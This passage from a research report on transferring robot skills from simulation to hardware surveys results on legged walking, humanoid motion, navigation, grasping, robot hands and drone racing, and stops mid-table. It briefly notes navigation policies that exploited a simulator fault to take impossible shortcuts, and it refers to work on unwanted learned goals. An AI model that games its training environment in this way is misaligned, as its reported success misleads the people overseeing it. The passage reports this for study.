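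Randomisation also cannot separate aims that coincide in every variant, such as the football robot's net and ball, because it varies the circumstances but not the reward. This limitation matters for the accounts of unwanted goals.

A simulator also provides information that no robot can observe, such as the exact position of everything in the room, and a policy that has this information learns faster. In *teacher-student training*, engineers first train a teacher policy that receives the true state of the simulation. They then train a student policy to imitate the teacher's actions using only the data that the robot's sensors will supply.

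Lin, Humplik and colleagues (2025), in *PROC4GEM*, used this method to train a four-legged robot to push a trolley across a living room to whatever piece of furniture a person names. The teacher learned by reinforcement learning in randomly generated rooms, without camera images, which take a lot of computation to render. The team collected hundreds of thousands of its successful runs, rendered what the robot's cameras would have seen, and trained the student, Google's general-purpose model Gemini, to predict the teacher's commands. In a simulated copy of the test room, the teacher succeeded in 85 per cent of attempts and the student in 53 per cent. The student then worked on the real robot without any real training data. In seven of ten trials, it pushed the trolley to a 1.5-metre toy giraffe, a kind of target that was not in its simulated training.

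A policy trained to imitate successful runs sees few examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. A teacher policy that is given the armchair's location doesn't need to look for it, so it is a poor model for a student policy that does.

*RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) avoided the first of these problems, and also the excessive caution of policies trained with plain randomisation. It trained a walking policy for the A1, a 12-kilogram four-legged robot from Unitree, in two stages. In the first, the policy received eight extra numbers summarising seventeen facts about the simulated conditions, including the friction, the load and the strength of each motor. Reinforcement learning jointly optimised the policy and the summary.

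Those facts are not available on a real hillside, so in the second stage another network learned to estimate the eight numbers from the last half-second of movement. It can do this because a leg seldom moves exactly as the policy commanded, and the difference depends on the load and the ground. Kumar and colleagues trained this network while the simulated robot walked using the network's own estimates. The estimates were useless at first, so the network learned from stumbles as well as from smooth walking.

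On the robot, the weights of both networks stay fixed. Only the eight numbers change, and the second network updates them about ten times a second. Kumar and colleagues compared the methods in simulation, in conditions that went slightly beyond the training ranges and changed while the robot was walking. The adaptive policy succeeded in 73.5 per cent of trials, and a policy with plain domain randomisation in 62.4 per cent. A version that received the true conditions, which no real robot could have, reached 76.2 per cent, so half a second of movement contained most of the information the policy needed. A network that estimated the physical quantities themselves did worse, at 56.5 per cent. The policy needs information only about the effect on a leg, which can be the same for different physical causes.

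The A1's behavior was consistent with the theory of caution. When it carried more than 8 kilograms with the adaptive network switched off, it rarely fell, but it didn't move forward. It could carry 12 kilograms, its own weight, with the network on.

### OpenAI's robot hand

OpenAI began trying to train a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube in May 2017. A simulated hand could do it by July, but a year later the real hand could still only turn a block, according to OpenAI's later announcement of the Rubik's Cube result. Transferring the skill from the simulator to the hardware took most of the project.

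In the 2018 block task, the hand held a block on its palm and turned it to match a target orientation, then got a new target. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 targets in a row. During training, the program gave a reward for each reduction in the angle to the target, a bonus of 5 for reaching it and a penalty of 20 for a drop. The median number of targets reached was 50 in simulation, the maximum, and 13 on the robot, where ten trials ranged from 1 to 50.

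Andrychowicz and colleagues then removed parts of the randomisation. Without any, the median on the robot was 0. It was 2 when they removed only the random physics, and also 2 when they removed only the simulated delays, motor slack and other effects that the physics engine lacked. The policy network also had a memory that carried information from one step to the next, and a version without it had a median of only 3.5. After the hand had manipulated a block for five simulated seconds, the team could tell from the memory with 80% accuracy whether the block was larger or smaller than average, although nobody had trained the network to record its size.

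The team had chosen the ranges by hand, over months of trial and error. For the cube, Akkaya and colleagues automated the choice. Their algorithm starts from a single simulator with measured settings. It repeatedly picks one setting, fixes it at one edge of its current range, draws the others at random and records how well the policy does. If the policy's average performance over enough attempts is above an upper threshold, the algorithm widens the range a little at that edge. If the average is below a lower threshold, the algorithm narrows the range. Training therefore gets harder only as fast as the policy improves. By the end, gravity varied between 6 and 14 metres per second squared, compared with 9.8 on Earth.

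They tested the effect on the old block task, with 500 trials of each policy in simulation and ten on the robot:

| Policy | Average successes in simulation (maximum 50) | Average successes on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, original test | 43.4 | 18.8 |
| 2018 policy, tested again in 2019 | 33.8 | 4.0 |
| Ranges chosen by hand, new training | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
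| Automatic ranges, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The policy with ranges chosen by hand did slightly better in simulation than the one with automatic ranges and equal training time, but only about a fifth as well on the robot. Nobody could have told from the simulated scores alone which policy would transfer. A policy that had worked in 2018 mostly failed when it was retested a year later, presumably because the team had modified the hand and the simulator in the meantime. ANYmal's policies, by contrast, kept working through three months of wear and several changes of parts. It would be unwise to treat transfer as a permanent property of a policy.

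Existing software chose the moves to solve the cube, and the policy had to carry them out using only the five-fingered robot hand. In each of ten trials, Akkaya and colleagues gave it the same sequence of 26 quarter-turns, the most that any scrambled cube requires, along with the flips needed to bring the right face to the top. The best policy completed the sequence in two trials and got at least halfway in six. Getting halfway corresponds to solving a cube that needs 15 quarter-turns. A policy trained with manually chosen randomization ranges never got halfway. These results come from a cube with internal sensors that measured how far each face had turned. When the system had to estimate this from camera images, it got halfway in two trials and never finished.

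Akkaya and colleagues had predicted that the policy would learn to adapt, because a network of limited size trained with enough variety cannot store a separate solution for every simulator and has to infer which one it is in. Their tests in simulation fit this prediction. The hand's first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds. When the team wiped the network's memory in the middle of a trial, flips became slow again and then recovered. Hubinger and colleagues reasoned similarly when they expected varied training to favour a general ability over ready-made responses. However, this network learned to estimate physical conditions without searching among plans or having an objective of its own, so the result supports only part of their argument.

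The hand's connection with video games is the software used to train it. OpenAI trained the hand with Rapid, the system it had built to train its Dota 2 agent, OpenAI Five. Rapid runs many copies of a policy at once and pools the resulting data. For the block task, 384 machines ran the current policy in randomised simulators and sent the results to a single machine with eight graphics processors, which updated the weights and sent them back. This produced about two years of simulated experience an hour. Andrychowicz and colleagues used the game agent's implementation of the learning algorithm "without any modifications".

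OpenAI reused the method and code from its Dota agent to train the robot hand. According to OpenAI, the hand had its own network design, environment and training settings, and its policy learned from scratch, with no weights from the Dota agent. OpenAI also borrowed domain randomisation from its robotics work to train the Dota agent. The two projects were comparable in size, with roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience for the cube and 40,000 for Dota. The learning algorithm's success at both tasks is important, but it is not evidence that a skill or goal learned in a game can transfer to a robot hand.

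### Simulators rebuilt from video

Randomisation made up for simulators that were hard to make accurate. Since 2025, making them accurate has become easier. Lin and colleagues scanned the furniture in their test room, and when they added the scans to the training rooms, the student's success in the simulated copy of the test room rose from 53 to 70 per cent. In 2026, teams used general-purpose models for much of the modelling. Some replace the physics engine with a world model, a network that learns to predict what a robot will observe next. The others keep the engine and use a model to write the scene.

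*Real2Gym* (Ren, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from one video of a person or robot doing a task. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, estimates the shapes and positions of the objects and writes code for a matching scene. It compares rendered images with the video and corrects mismatches, checking especially the moments when a hand touches or releases something. A simulated robot then attempts the task in MuJoCo to check that its gripper can hold the objects and that they stay where it puts them. Finally, the system varies the shapes, positions and lighting in the scene and keeps the variants in which the task still works.

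The same model then practises in these scenes by writing short control programs. After each attempt, a separate process turns successes and failures into written guidance. When the robot had to hang a mug on a rack, for instance, the useful lesson was to turn the mug until the handle was visible before approaching the rack. The model's weights never change. Instead, a set of notes and rules of motion is carried over from the simulator to the real robot arm, and the model fits them to the object positions its cameras currently show.

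Ren and colleagues tried four tasks on the arm, with ten trials of each. With the guidance, the system succeeded every time. Without it, the average success rate was 45 per cent, and the system never put a plate on a narrow shelf. GPT-6 Astra, with a simpler harness and no practice, always toasted the bread and put the cup in the microwave, but always failed with the mug and the plate. Practice therefore saved time on the two easier tasks and turned failure into success on the two harder ones. The system was still slow, taking about twenty minutes to toast bread even with the guidance.

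The comparison on the real arm does not show how much of the gain came from the simulator, because the guidance also drew on the original video. In simulated trials that separated the two, the system succeeded in 75 per cent of tasks when it had only the demonstration and 92 per cent with guidance from practice, so the practice seems to have contributed something beyond the demonstration. The hardware tests used one type of arm with a simple two-fingered gripper. The system also plans in stages that are too coarse for tasks that need constant fine correction, such as manipulating a cube with a robot hand, as OpenAI did.

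A rebuilt scene can also look right but behave wrongly. Dong and colleagues found that developers check most reconstructions against photographs and scans, and seldom against recorded motion. They cite clinic rooms rebuilt from photographs, where moving one device slightly determined whether a robot arm could reach the device's screen. Visual comparison doesn't reveal that difference. A few systems do test behaviour. Vid2Sid, for example, compares videos of the real and simulated robot and keeps the physical settings that best reproduce the real movement. This is again system identification, with a model in place of the engineer.

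## Which movement and handling skills have survived the move to hardware?

Walking has survived the move best. Robots that learn to walk, dance or balance in a simulator do nearly as well on a real floor, but results are less consistent for tasks that rely more on hands and cameras. Much of the published evidence consists of videos, which prove only that a robot did something at least once. Trials that report the number of attempts and include the failures are stronger evidence, and most robotics papers mix the two. Even a success rate from counted trials can mislead, because two policies with the same rate can differ a good deal in robustness, and some failures matter far more than others (*The Reality Gap in Robotics*, 2025).

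### Walking and whole-body movement

Four-legged robots were the first to transfer skills from simulation to hardware, with ANYmal in 2019 and the A1 in 2021. Lin and colleagues, whose trolley-pushing robot builds on this work, also cite a 2020 policy for difficult terrain and a 2022 policy that added depth sensing. Xue, Ben and colleagues (2025) observe in *VIRAL* that by late 2025 legged robots usually learned to walk in simulation.

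Humanoids took longer, partly because engineers had to design a new reward for each kind of movement. A reward for walking forward barely helps a robot learn to dance or get up off the floor. In *SONIC*, Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training one policy to copy people. At each moment the policy receives the next few poses from a recording of a human performer, and it earns reward for keeping the robot's body close to them. The NVIDIA team trained it on 611 hours of recorded motion, using 128 graphics processors for a week. The policy works from the target poses and the last ten readings of the robot's joints and balance, without a camera.

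The team then had a Unitree G1 humanoid attempt 124 varied motions, once in simulation and once on hardware. It completed all 124 in simulation and 123 on hardware. The average position error across the body, measured relative to the robot's pelvis, rose from 22.3 millimetres in simulation to 25.7 on hardware. Nearly all of the increase was in the lower body. Upper-body error barely changed, from 21.8 to 22.2 millimetres, while error at the feet rose from 29.0 to 53.7.

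The robot attempted each motion once, so the test shows the range of motions it can perform but gives little evidence of how reliably it can repeat any of them. The standard was also fairly lenient. An attempt failed if the pelvis, a hand or a foot was more than 25 centimetres too high or too low, and drifting across the floor did not count against the robot. Misplacing a foot by five centimetres doesn't matter in a dance on a flat floor but could on a staircase, and Luo and colleagues had removed stair climbing from the training data.

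SONIC demonstrates its most striking behaviours in videos, without a count of hardware attempts. The videos show the robot crawling, kneeling, walking as if drunk, dancing to music and boxing without an opponent, which isn't evidence that it can fight. In a comparison with OpenHomie, a specialist walking controller, SONIC stayed up in 197 of 200 runs and OpenHomie in 86, but those runs took place in MuJoCo, a different simulator from the one SONIC trained in. Testing in a second simulator helps check that a policy hasn't merely learned the quirks of one physics engine, but it is no substitute for testing on a physical robot.

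### Finding the way

A wheeled robot hardly needs to balance, so navigation mostly tests whether a policy can use real camera images. *RoboTHOR* (Deitke, Han and colleagues, 2020) used 14 small apartments that existed both in a simulator and as physical rooms. The researchers trained a policy to find a television in 50 other simulated apartments, then tested it from easy, medium and hard starting points, graded by distance to the television. In simulated versions of the test rooms, it succeeded from 55 per cent of easy starting points, 29 per cent of medium ones and 1 per cent of hard ones. In the physical rooms, on an inexpensive wheeled robot called LoCoBot, the figures were 33, 17 and 0 per cent.

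One attempt on the robot could take ten minutes, so there cannot have been many. The hardware percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests as few as six attempts at each difficulty. The drop is plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

Deitke and colleagues also trained a policy in a simulated copy of the apartment where they would test it, so the rooms were not new to it. Its success rates from easy, medium and hard starts were 100, 100 and 94 per cent in simulation, and 100, 83 and 50 per cent on the robot. The robot often took a very roundabout route. On a score where 100 means always taking the shortest path, the policy's result from easy starts fell from 82 in simulation to 12 on the robot.

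The images were probably the problem. The real and simulated rooms looked much the same to a person, but when the team put matching pictures through a standard image network, the two sets formed separate clusters. Policies were also sensitive to changes in the camera. One trained with a 90-degree field of view and tested with 42.5 degrees succeeded on 16 per cent of the easy starts and none of the others, and the robot spent much of its time turning on the spot. The team also tried software that redrew real images in the style of the simulator, but the robot never found the television, even though the pictures looked convincing.

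In *Synthetic vs. Real Training Data for Visual Navigation*, Suomela, Kuruppu Arachchige and colleagues (2025) later replaced the image network with a small encoder that condenses several large vision models, each trained on a wide range of pictures. They kept the encoder's weights fixed while the rest of the policy learned. An operator drove their robot, a TurtleBot 4, along a corridor or through an office while it took a photograph every five seconds. The robot then had to repeat the route by heading for each photographed view in turn.

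Each policy made 63 attempts on the real robot. The policy trained in simulation succeeded in 75 per cent of them, and the same design trained on recordings from real robots succeeded in 44 per cent. The simulation-trained policy had ten times as many training samples, however. When the team used only 1.2 million simulated samples, to match the real dataset, success was only 22 per cent.

The amount of simulated data was only part of the explanation. During training in the simulator, the robot sometimes followed its own decisions, including bad ones, while a program that knew the map supplied the right action from wherever the robot ended up. A recording of somebody else's drive cannot provide these corrections. Without this practice, the policy did poorly even with all 12 million simulated samples, and it got stuck in the same way as the policy trained on real recordings, for example by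 spinning in place.

In a second comparison, with 48 attempts per system, the simulator-trained policy succeeded in 90 per cent and the best of three earlier systems, all trained on real data, in 40 per cent. The difference was largest on routes where the lighting had changed, with the simulator-trained policy succeeding in all 12 attempts and the others in none. The images seem to be less of an obstacle than they were, though these figures can't be compared directly with the 2020 ones because following photographs is easier than searching for a television.

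The simulator in this study used crude physics, moving the robot along its path without calculating any forces. That is good enough for a robot that rolls at 0.3 metres a second and chooses a new direction four times a second. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) cites a 2022 finding that lower-fidelity simulation can even improve real navigation. It also cites policies that learned to exploit a fault in the simulator by taking shortcuts through space that no robot could cross.

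### Pushing and grasping

Pushing is a fairly easy kind of handling because the robot doesn't have to hold anything. Lin and colleagues' trolley study compared the fine-tuned Gemini model with a smaller network trained on the same simulated runs. Over 10,000 trials in a simulated copy of the test room, the smaller network scored slightly higher, with 59.6 per cent against Gemini's 53.0. On the robot, with ten trials per setting, Gemini did better. When the target was out of sight at the start, the smaller network did far worse than Gemini, and it never pushed the trolley to the toy giraffe, which Gemini usually reached. As with OpenAI's robot hand, the simulated scores were a poor guide to which policy would transfer.

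The same robot also pushed the trolley to a person and to another robot, and moved it with a ten-kilogram load on top. Lin and colleagues describe these as ad hoc tests and give no success rates.

The G1 humanoid has since learned to combine walking with grasping. In *VIRAL* it uses a camera and three-fingered hands to walk between two tables, put down one object, pick up another, turn round and start again. It succeeded in 54 of 59 consecutive attempts, or 92 per cent. Xue and colleagues also had people steer the same robot through the task. An operator with over 1,000 hours of experience never failed and took 21.4 seconds per cycle, against 20.2 for the learned policy. A beginner succeeded 73 per cent of the time. The expert's perfect record indicates that the hardware could do the task, so the policy probably caused the five failures.

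The policy trained only in simulation, where people first steered the simulated robot through the task 200 times. Training attempts began from moments in those recordings, so the robot could practise grasping before it had learned to walk to the table. These starting points raised the teacher policy's success rate in simulation from less than 10 per cent to nearly 95 per cent. The robot also coped with different table heights, tablecloths, lighting and objects, but the evidence for that is video.

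Rayyan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FetchMan*, aimed for more variety by generating about 150,000 indoor scenes. In each, a scripted program walked a simulated G1 to a bowl and picked it up. The program had the exact position of everything and went through fixed phases of reaching, descending, closing and lifting. The policy had to imitate it from camera images and joint readings alone, and could not determine which phase the program was in. As a result, the robot tended to start grasping as soon as it got near a bowl, when it was still too far away. More demonstrations didn't fix this. Success in simulation rose to 67 per cent with 50,000 demonstrations and was still 67 per cent with 150,000.

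The team then switched to reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a successful fetch and 0 for anything else. Success in simulation rose to 83 of 100 trials. In rooms the real robot had never seen, its success rose from 17 of 30 to 22 of 30, so roughly all of the improvement carried over. When the robot started within reach of the bowl, it succeeded in 79 of 100 simulated attempts and 17 of 22 real ones.

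The remaining gap may be small, because 22 successes in 30 are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 56 and 86 per cent, which includes the simulated result. The simulated result is also probably a little high, because the team chose the version of the policy that did best on those 100 scenes. A bigger limitation is that every counted trial involved a bowl. A later version that fetches objects by name reached 62 per cent in simulation, but for the robot Rayyan and colleagues report only that it fetched several kinds of object and was noticeably less robust.

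Skills transfer more easily to robot arms fixed to a table. *MolmoB0T* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, trained a policy on simulated demonstrations of picking up and placing objects, with no data from real robots. On a Franka arm in four real settings, the policy succeeded in 95 of 120 trials, or 79 per cent. π0.5, a vision-language-action model trained on more than 10,000 hours of real robot data, succeeded in 39 per cent of trials in the same settings. The MolmoB0T policy started from a network pretrained on images and text, so it didn't learn to recognise objects from the simulator. Its average in simulation was lower, at 64 per cent, because those tests included different and often harder tasks, so the scores don't show that it works better on hardware than in simulation.

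### Doors, soft things and precise work

The same project trained a policy to pull doors open with a Rainbow RB-Y1, a wheeled robot with two arms. It opened 77.7 per cent of doors in simulation. In nine real attempts, it gripped the handle four times and opened the door twice. If the true success rate were 77.7 per cent, two or fewer successes in nine attempts would occur less than once in a thousand times. But hardware faults disrupted the trials, and nobody can tell how many of the failures they caused.

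Opening a door requires more precision than picking up a bowl, because the door swings about its hinge while the robot holds on, and an error in the hand's path puts force on the handle. Turning the faces of a Rubik's Cube requires more precision than either, and OpenAI's robot hand seldom completed the sequence of turns.

Fewer results exist for soft objects. *MolmoB0T* left out deformable objects and tasks with a lot of contact, because the project kept to what its engine could simulate accurately. Xue and colleagues think engineers could simulate scooping rice, lifting noodles with tongs or cutting garlic, but that each task would need its own careful tuning of materials. Doing this for everything in a kitchen might take more work than collecting real data. They think a few days of good recordings from a person steering the robot can often beat months of simulator work on a particular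 task. The shortage of results is therefore partly due to the effort simulation requires, and it is weak evidence that such skills could never transfer.

To get SONIC's robot to handle objects, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a vision-language-action model on recorded demonstrations by human operators and had it send commands to SONIC. The robot put an apple on a plate in 18 of 20 trials. In 6 of 10 trials, it picked up a drink can, opened a bin by stepping on the pedal and threw the can in. The simulator had taught the robot only how to move and balance, while the decisions about the apple and the can came from the real demonstrations.

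### Why legs transfer better than hands

The table gives counted results, except where it notes otherwise. Simulated and real tests matched closely in only some of the rows.

| Skill and robot | Source | In simulation | On hardware | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking at a set speed, ANYmal | Hwangbo and colleagues | about 1% speed error | 2.2% speed error | Few contacts; learned motor model; fast correction |
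| Copying human movements, G1 | Luo and colleagues | 124 of 124 | 123 of 124 | No camera; flat floor; fast correction |
| Finding a television, LoCoBot | Deitke and colleagues | 55%, 29%, 1% (easy, medium, hard) | 33%, 17%, 0% (few trials) | Image network treated real rooms as different |
| Following a photographed route, TurtleBot 4 | Suomela and colleagues | Compared instead with training on real data (44% on hardware) | 75% of 63 | Broadly trained image encoder; practice at recovering |
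| Pushing a trolley, Barkour | Lin and colleagues | 53% of 10,000 (furniture) | 7 of 10 (giraffe) | No grasp needed; separate controller for the legs |
| Carrying objects between tables, G1 | Xue and colleagues | Nearly 95% (teacher policy) | 54 of 59 | Narrow task; finger motors matched to the simulator |
| Fetching a bowl, G1 | Rayyan and colleagues | 83 of 100 | 22 of 30 | Varied scenes; one kind of object |
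| Picking and placing, Franka arm | *MolmoB0T* | 64% (different tests) | 95 of 120 | Rigid objects; fixed base; practice at retrying |
| Opening a door, RB-Y1 | *MolmoB0T* | 77.7% | 2 of 9 | Sustained contact; hardware faults |
| Turning a block in a robot hand | Akkaya and colleagues | 46.7 of 50 on average | 32.0 of 50 on average | Many changing contacts; a drop ends the trial |

Differences in contact explain much of the pattern. A walking robot mainly touches the floor, and a few numbers, such as friction, slope and the robot's own weight, describe most of what can vary, so engineers can randomise all of them over wide ranges. A hand meets objects of every shape and weight, at several points at once, and small errors decide whether something slips. Leg motors in modern humanoids are also fairly easy to model because they tend to have low gear ratios. The G1's finger motors have high gear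 ratios, with more friction and slack, so Xue and colleagues had to use system identification on the fingers, with a grasp as the test movement.

An error in one simulated property, such as an object's weight, can be enough to make a skill unreliable on a real robot. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) tests the same policies on a real robot and in a simulated copy of its tasks. GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's vision-language-action model, put a single object in a bin in 9 of 9 simulated episodes and 3 of 9 real ones. The paper attributes the poor results on bin tasks mainly to the real plastic bin, which weighed far less than the simulated one, so the robot easily knocked it out of place.

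Walking also gives a policy many chances to correct itself. The controller that keeps the G1 upright in *FetchMan* runs fifty times a second. The policy that directs the arm issues ten commands a second but uses a new image only after every eight commands, so the hand relies on an old image for 0.8 seconds at a time. *NavRL++* (2026) found that a navigation policy performed only slightly worse when slowed to five decisions a second, but failed considerably more often at two. Lin and colleagues' robot also received only two commands a second, but it had more time to react because a trolley is slow and a separate controller was moving the legs.

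A robot can usually recover from a bad step by taking another, but a hand that closes too soon may knock a bowl off the table, and then even a fast correction won't help. If the object stays within reach, the robot can try again, provided its training included retries. *MolmoB0T*'s demonstrations contained failed grasps followed by new attempts, and training sampled those moments three times as often. Xue and colleagues similarly found that a student policy trained only on the teacher's own runs was brittle on hardware and did much better when half the training runs followed the student's decisions.

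Vision is harder to assess. When Rayyan and colleagues replaced their image encoder, DINOv3, with another called SigLIP, the success rate of the version trained by imitation fell from 67 to 42 per cent in simulation, and from 17 of 30 to none of 10 on the robot. They attribute this to DINOv3 representing geometry better. That can't fully explain the drop, since *MolmoB0T* also used a SigLIP encoder and got 79 per cent on its arm. The rest of the network, the number of images it receives and the steadiness of a camera on a tabletop rig may all matter. The humanoid was also sensitive to the form of the policy's outputs. With DINOv3 in place, changing them from small adjustments to absolute joint positions gave 45 per cent in simulation and none of 10 on the robot.

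Still, the visual gap looks easier to close, because engineers can borrow an encoder already trained on millions of real pictures, and nothing comparable yet exists for the feel of a sticking drawer or a wet plate. In 2025 Xue and colleagues wrote that robotics had found the "sweet spot" for simulator training in walking but not in handling. The 2026 results weaken that verdict for picking up and putting down rigid objects, but it still holds for almost everything else people do with their hands.

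## Do tactics learned against simulated opponents work on real machines?

A real opponent reacts to the robot and may do something that no simulated opponent did, a problem engineers can't solve by measuring friction or motors more carefully. Contests are also the closest thing in robotics to the training that worried Ngo, in which agents learn by trying to outcompete one another. But some of the best-known victories over human champions came from policies trained without an opponent, so those victories are evidence about speed and control more than about tactics.

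### Beating champions by flying fast

Racing pilots steer small four-rotor drones through a series of gates using video from an onboard camera. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, an autonomous drone that raced three human champions. The team trained Swift's policy without opponents in a detailed simulation of the drone's aerodynamics, motors and battery. The policy earned reward for progress towards the next gate, for pointing the camera at that gate and for smooth commands, and it lost 5 for hitting a gate or leaving the course. The team then recorded about 50 seconds of real flight, added the measured errors to the simulator and trained the policy a little more.

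The races covered three laps of a 75-metre indoor track. Swift won five of nine against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper, or 15 of 25 in all. Its fastest race was half a second quicker than the fastest by a human pilot.

Swift's policy received the drone's own position and motion, the position of the next gate and its own last command, but nothing about the other drone. Four of Swift's ten losses came from colliding with that drone. Human pilots slow down when they have a clear lead, to reduce the risk of a crash. Swift flew just as hard whether it was ahead or behind, because nothing in the policy's input indicated that it was in a race.

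Swift raced on a track that its developers had studied closely. At a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, the organisers supplied the drones, chose the hall and banned outside help with navigation. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, from Delft University of Technology, which used one camera and a motion sensor. Its control network, with three layers of 64 neurons, sent commands directly to the motors 500 times a second. The network had also learned alone, in a simulator with heavily randomised physics.

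The Delft drone beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament, although the official results list no finishing time for either drone in the final. DeGeurin (2026), in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, calls this the first win by an AI drone over a human pilot in an international racing competition. The drone's fastest time for the two laps was 16.56 seconds. The simulator had predicted the drone's times well but not its crashes, because it did not reproduce the errors the drone made when estimating its position from camera images. The drone came third in a separate race between four autonomous drones, which Bahnam and colleagues attribute to its lack of any way to avoid collisions.

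In the next final, in January 2026, the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim beat an autonomous drone from the Technology Innovation Institute's racing team by five heats to four. The tactics in that match came from Kim. *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) reports that he often let the drone lead in the early heats, flew clean lines and took advantage when it crashed. In the ninth heat, the drone clipped a gate and could not recover. Earlier the same day, four autonomous drones had raced each other. Two hit gates almost at once, a third spiralled off course, and one finished.

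### Drones that train against each other

Training against opponents changes what a policy can learn. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained two drones against each other in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim simulator and dropped the usual reward for progress. A drone earned 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing it while behind, and 50 for finishing a lap first. It lost 2 points for a crash that ended its race, 0.1 for a lesser contact, and a small amount for turning sharply. It received no direct reward for speed, overtaking or blocking.

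The team then flew the policies on 32-gram drones in a hall where motion-capture cameras tracked both aircraft and supplied each policy with its rival's position and velocity. On the harder of two tracks, the competitively trained policy raced one trained alone with the progress reward. It won two of three real races, and the third was a draw after a collision. In simulation it had won 42 of 50 on that track. Three races are a very small sample, but the transfer results also favoured the competitive policy. On the simpler track, its average speed differed between simulation and hardware by 0.43 metres a second, compared with 0.76 for the policy trained alone.

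Tactics appeared on the real drones too. In one race, the drone that was slightly ahead flew wide as it entered a gate, forcing its rival outward and into the frame. When the rival had crashed, the policy took a safer path, and its top speed on the harder track fell from 9.9 to 8.7 metres a second. Pasumarti and colleagues interpret this as risk aversion, since the rewards for being first are secure once the other drone is out.

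These tactics were also brittle. One of the comparison policies transferred badly and lost consistently to its other opponents. But it drew all three real races against the competitive policy, because its erratic flying made the competitive policy's drone crash, twice when that drone had a clear lead. The competitive policy had trained with a single partner, which presumably had not prepared it for such an erratic opponent.

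Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried to fix that weakness with a *league*, a varied set of opponents. Their learner practised in simulated four-drone races. Three-quarters of the time, its opponents were earlier versions of itself. Otherwise they came from a fixed pool of 20 policies, including four that ignored the other drones. The reward was mostly for progress, with a small bonus for race position and penalties for flying very close to another drone or hitting one.

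In simulated tests, how well a policy raced depended on the opponents it had trained with. When four copies of a policy trained alone raced each other, they collided at the first gate 85 per cent of the time because they all chose the same line. Policies that had trained together in a fixed group avoided one another almost perfectly. But when each raced copies of itself, they completed only about 60 per cent of the distance on average, so they had learned their partners' habits more than how to share a track. The league policy completed about 90 per cent with four drones, though this fell to 56 per cent with eight. Training against varied opponents seems to help a policy handle unfamiliar opponents, roughly as domain randomisation helps it handle unfamiliar physics.

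The real races were against Marvin Schaepper, who had also raced Swift. In five one-on-one races, the league policy always finished, while Schaepper completed an average of 53 per cent of the distance. In four races against three autonomous drones, he completed an average of 58 per cent and the drones 92 per cent. He came second once, after two of the drones had hit each other, and last in the other three races. Alone on the track, he was almost as fast as the policy, with a best lap of 5.19 seconds to its 5.10. Geles and colleagues conclude that competition made him take risks, while the policy kept its safety margins.

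That is plausible, and Schaepper said that falling behind early pushes pilots into riskier lines. But the contest was uneven. A system of 42 cameras gave the policy the position and velocity of every drone, while Schaepper had only the view from his own drone's camera and could not see what was behind him. Neither this experiment nor Pasumarti and colleagues' experiment shows that a drone could use the same tactics with only its onboard sensors.

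Geles and colleagues describe blocking, giving way and allowing for a rival's downwash as behaviours that nobody programmed. They also write that the policy learned to be safe "without explicit safety constraints", which is true only in a narrow sense because the reward penalised closeness and collisions. Training taught the drone to keep away from others, but it worked out for itself when and how. Part of the evidence that the drone anticipates its opponents' movements comes from the critic, whose predictions of future reward drop in the space ahead of an opponent's path. But the critic does not fly the drone, and the coin experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows that a critic and a policy can learn different things.

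### Football and table tennis

Google DeepMind's miniature humanoids, described in *Science Robotics* in 2024, are the standard example of tactics transferring to legged robots. Each robot had 20 powered joints and played one-against-one football. The team first trained separate skills in simulation, then combined them and continued with self-play, and copied the result to real robots without further training. The robots walked, turned, kicked, got up quickly after falling and moved smoothly from one action to the next. They also learned to anticipate where the ball would go and to block an opponent's shots. The fall recovery is weak evidence for self-play because the team had trained that skill beforehand. Anticipation and blocking are better evidence because the rewards were few and simple.

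The most ambitious recent claim comes from the company Skild AI, whose *Physical Self-Play* (2026) describes football training for S1, a foundation model for robots (a large network pretrained on broad data before it learns particular tasks). In Isaac Sim, the policy played against recent versions of itself for the equivalent of 140 years. Skild reports that, although rewarded only for scoring, it learned to stand up after a fall, dribble past a defender, shield the ball and tackle. The company then put the policy into a humanoid and released a video of a match. Takahashi (2026), in *Skild AI teaches S1 robot to play soccer*, adds that early games with four agents show some passing.

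Skild's video shows that the policy can play on hardware, but gives little evidence of how well, because Skild did not report the match score or the number of trials, or describe the opponent. It is also unclear how much the robot learned from self-play. S1's pretraining included videos of people and recordings of people steering robots, and according to Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer* (2026), drills based on human movement came before the self-play. People dribble and shield the ball too, so the policy may have started with those movements and needed only to learn when to use them.

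*First 11 vs 11 humanoid soccer game played at RoboCup 2026* (Smith, 2026) reports a match between two full humanoid teams from Bremen and Leipzig. A match like this is evidence of transfer only if the robots learned their tactics in simulation, and many football robots have relied on tactics that their programmers wrote.

In table tennis, by contrast, a robot has played people without having trained against an opponent. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested a robot arm on rails against 29 people of varying ability. It won 13 matches, beating all the beginners and a little over half of the intermediate players, and lost to everyone more advanced. The team had trained its strokes in the MuJoCo simulator on the paths of balls that people had hit, and collected new paths as people played the robot. During a match, a separate part of the system chose among the strokes, partly using statistics it gathered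 about the opponent. The robot therefore adapted to its opponents, but engineers had designed that adaptation, whereas the drones' blocking emerged from simulated contests.

The table below sets out what the rewards contained and which behaviours reached hardware.

| Behaviour | Project | What training rewarded | On hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
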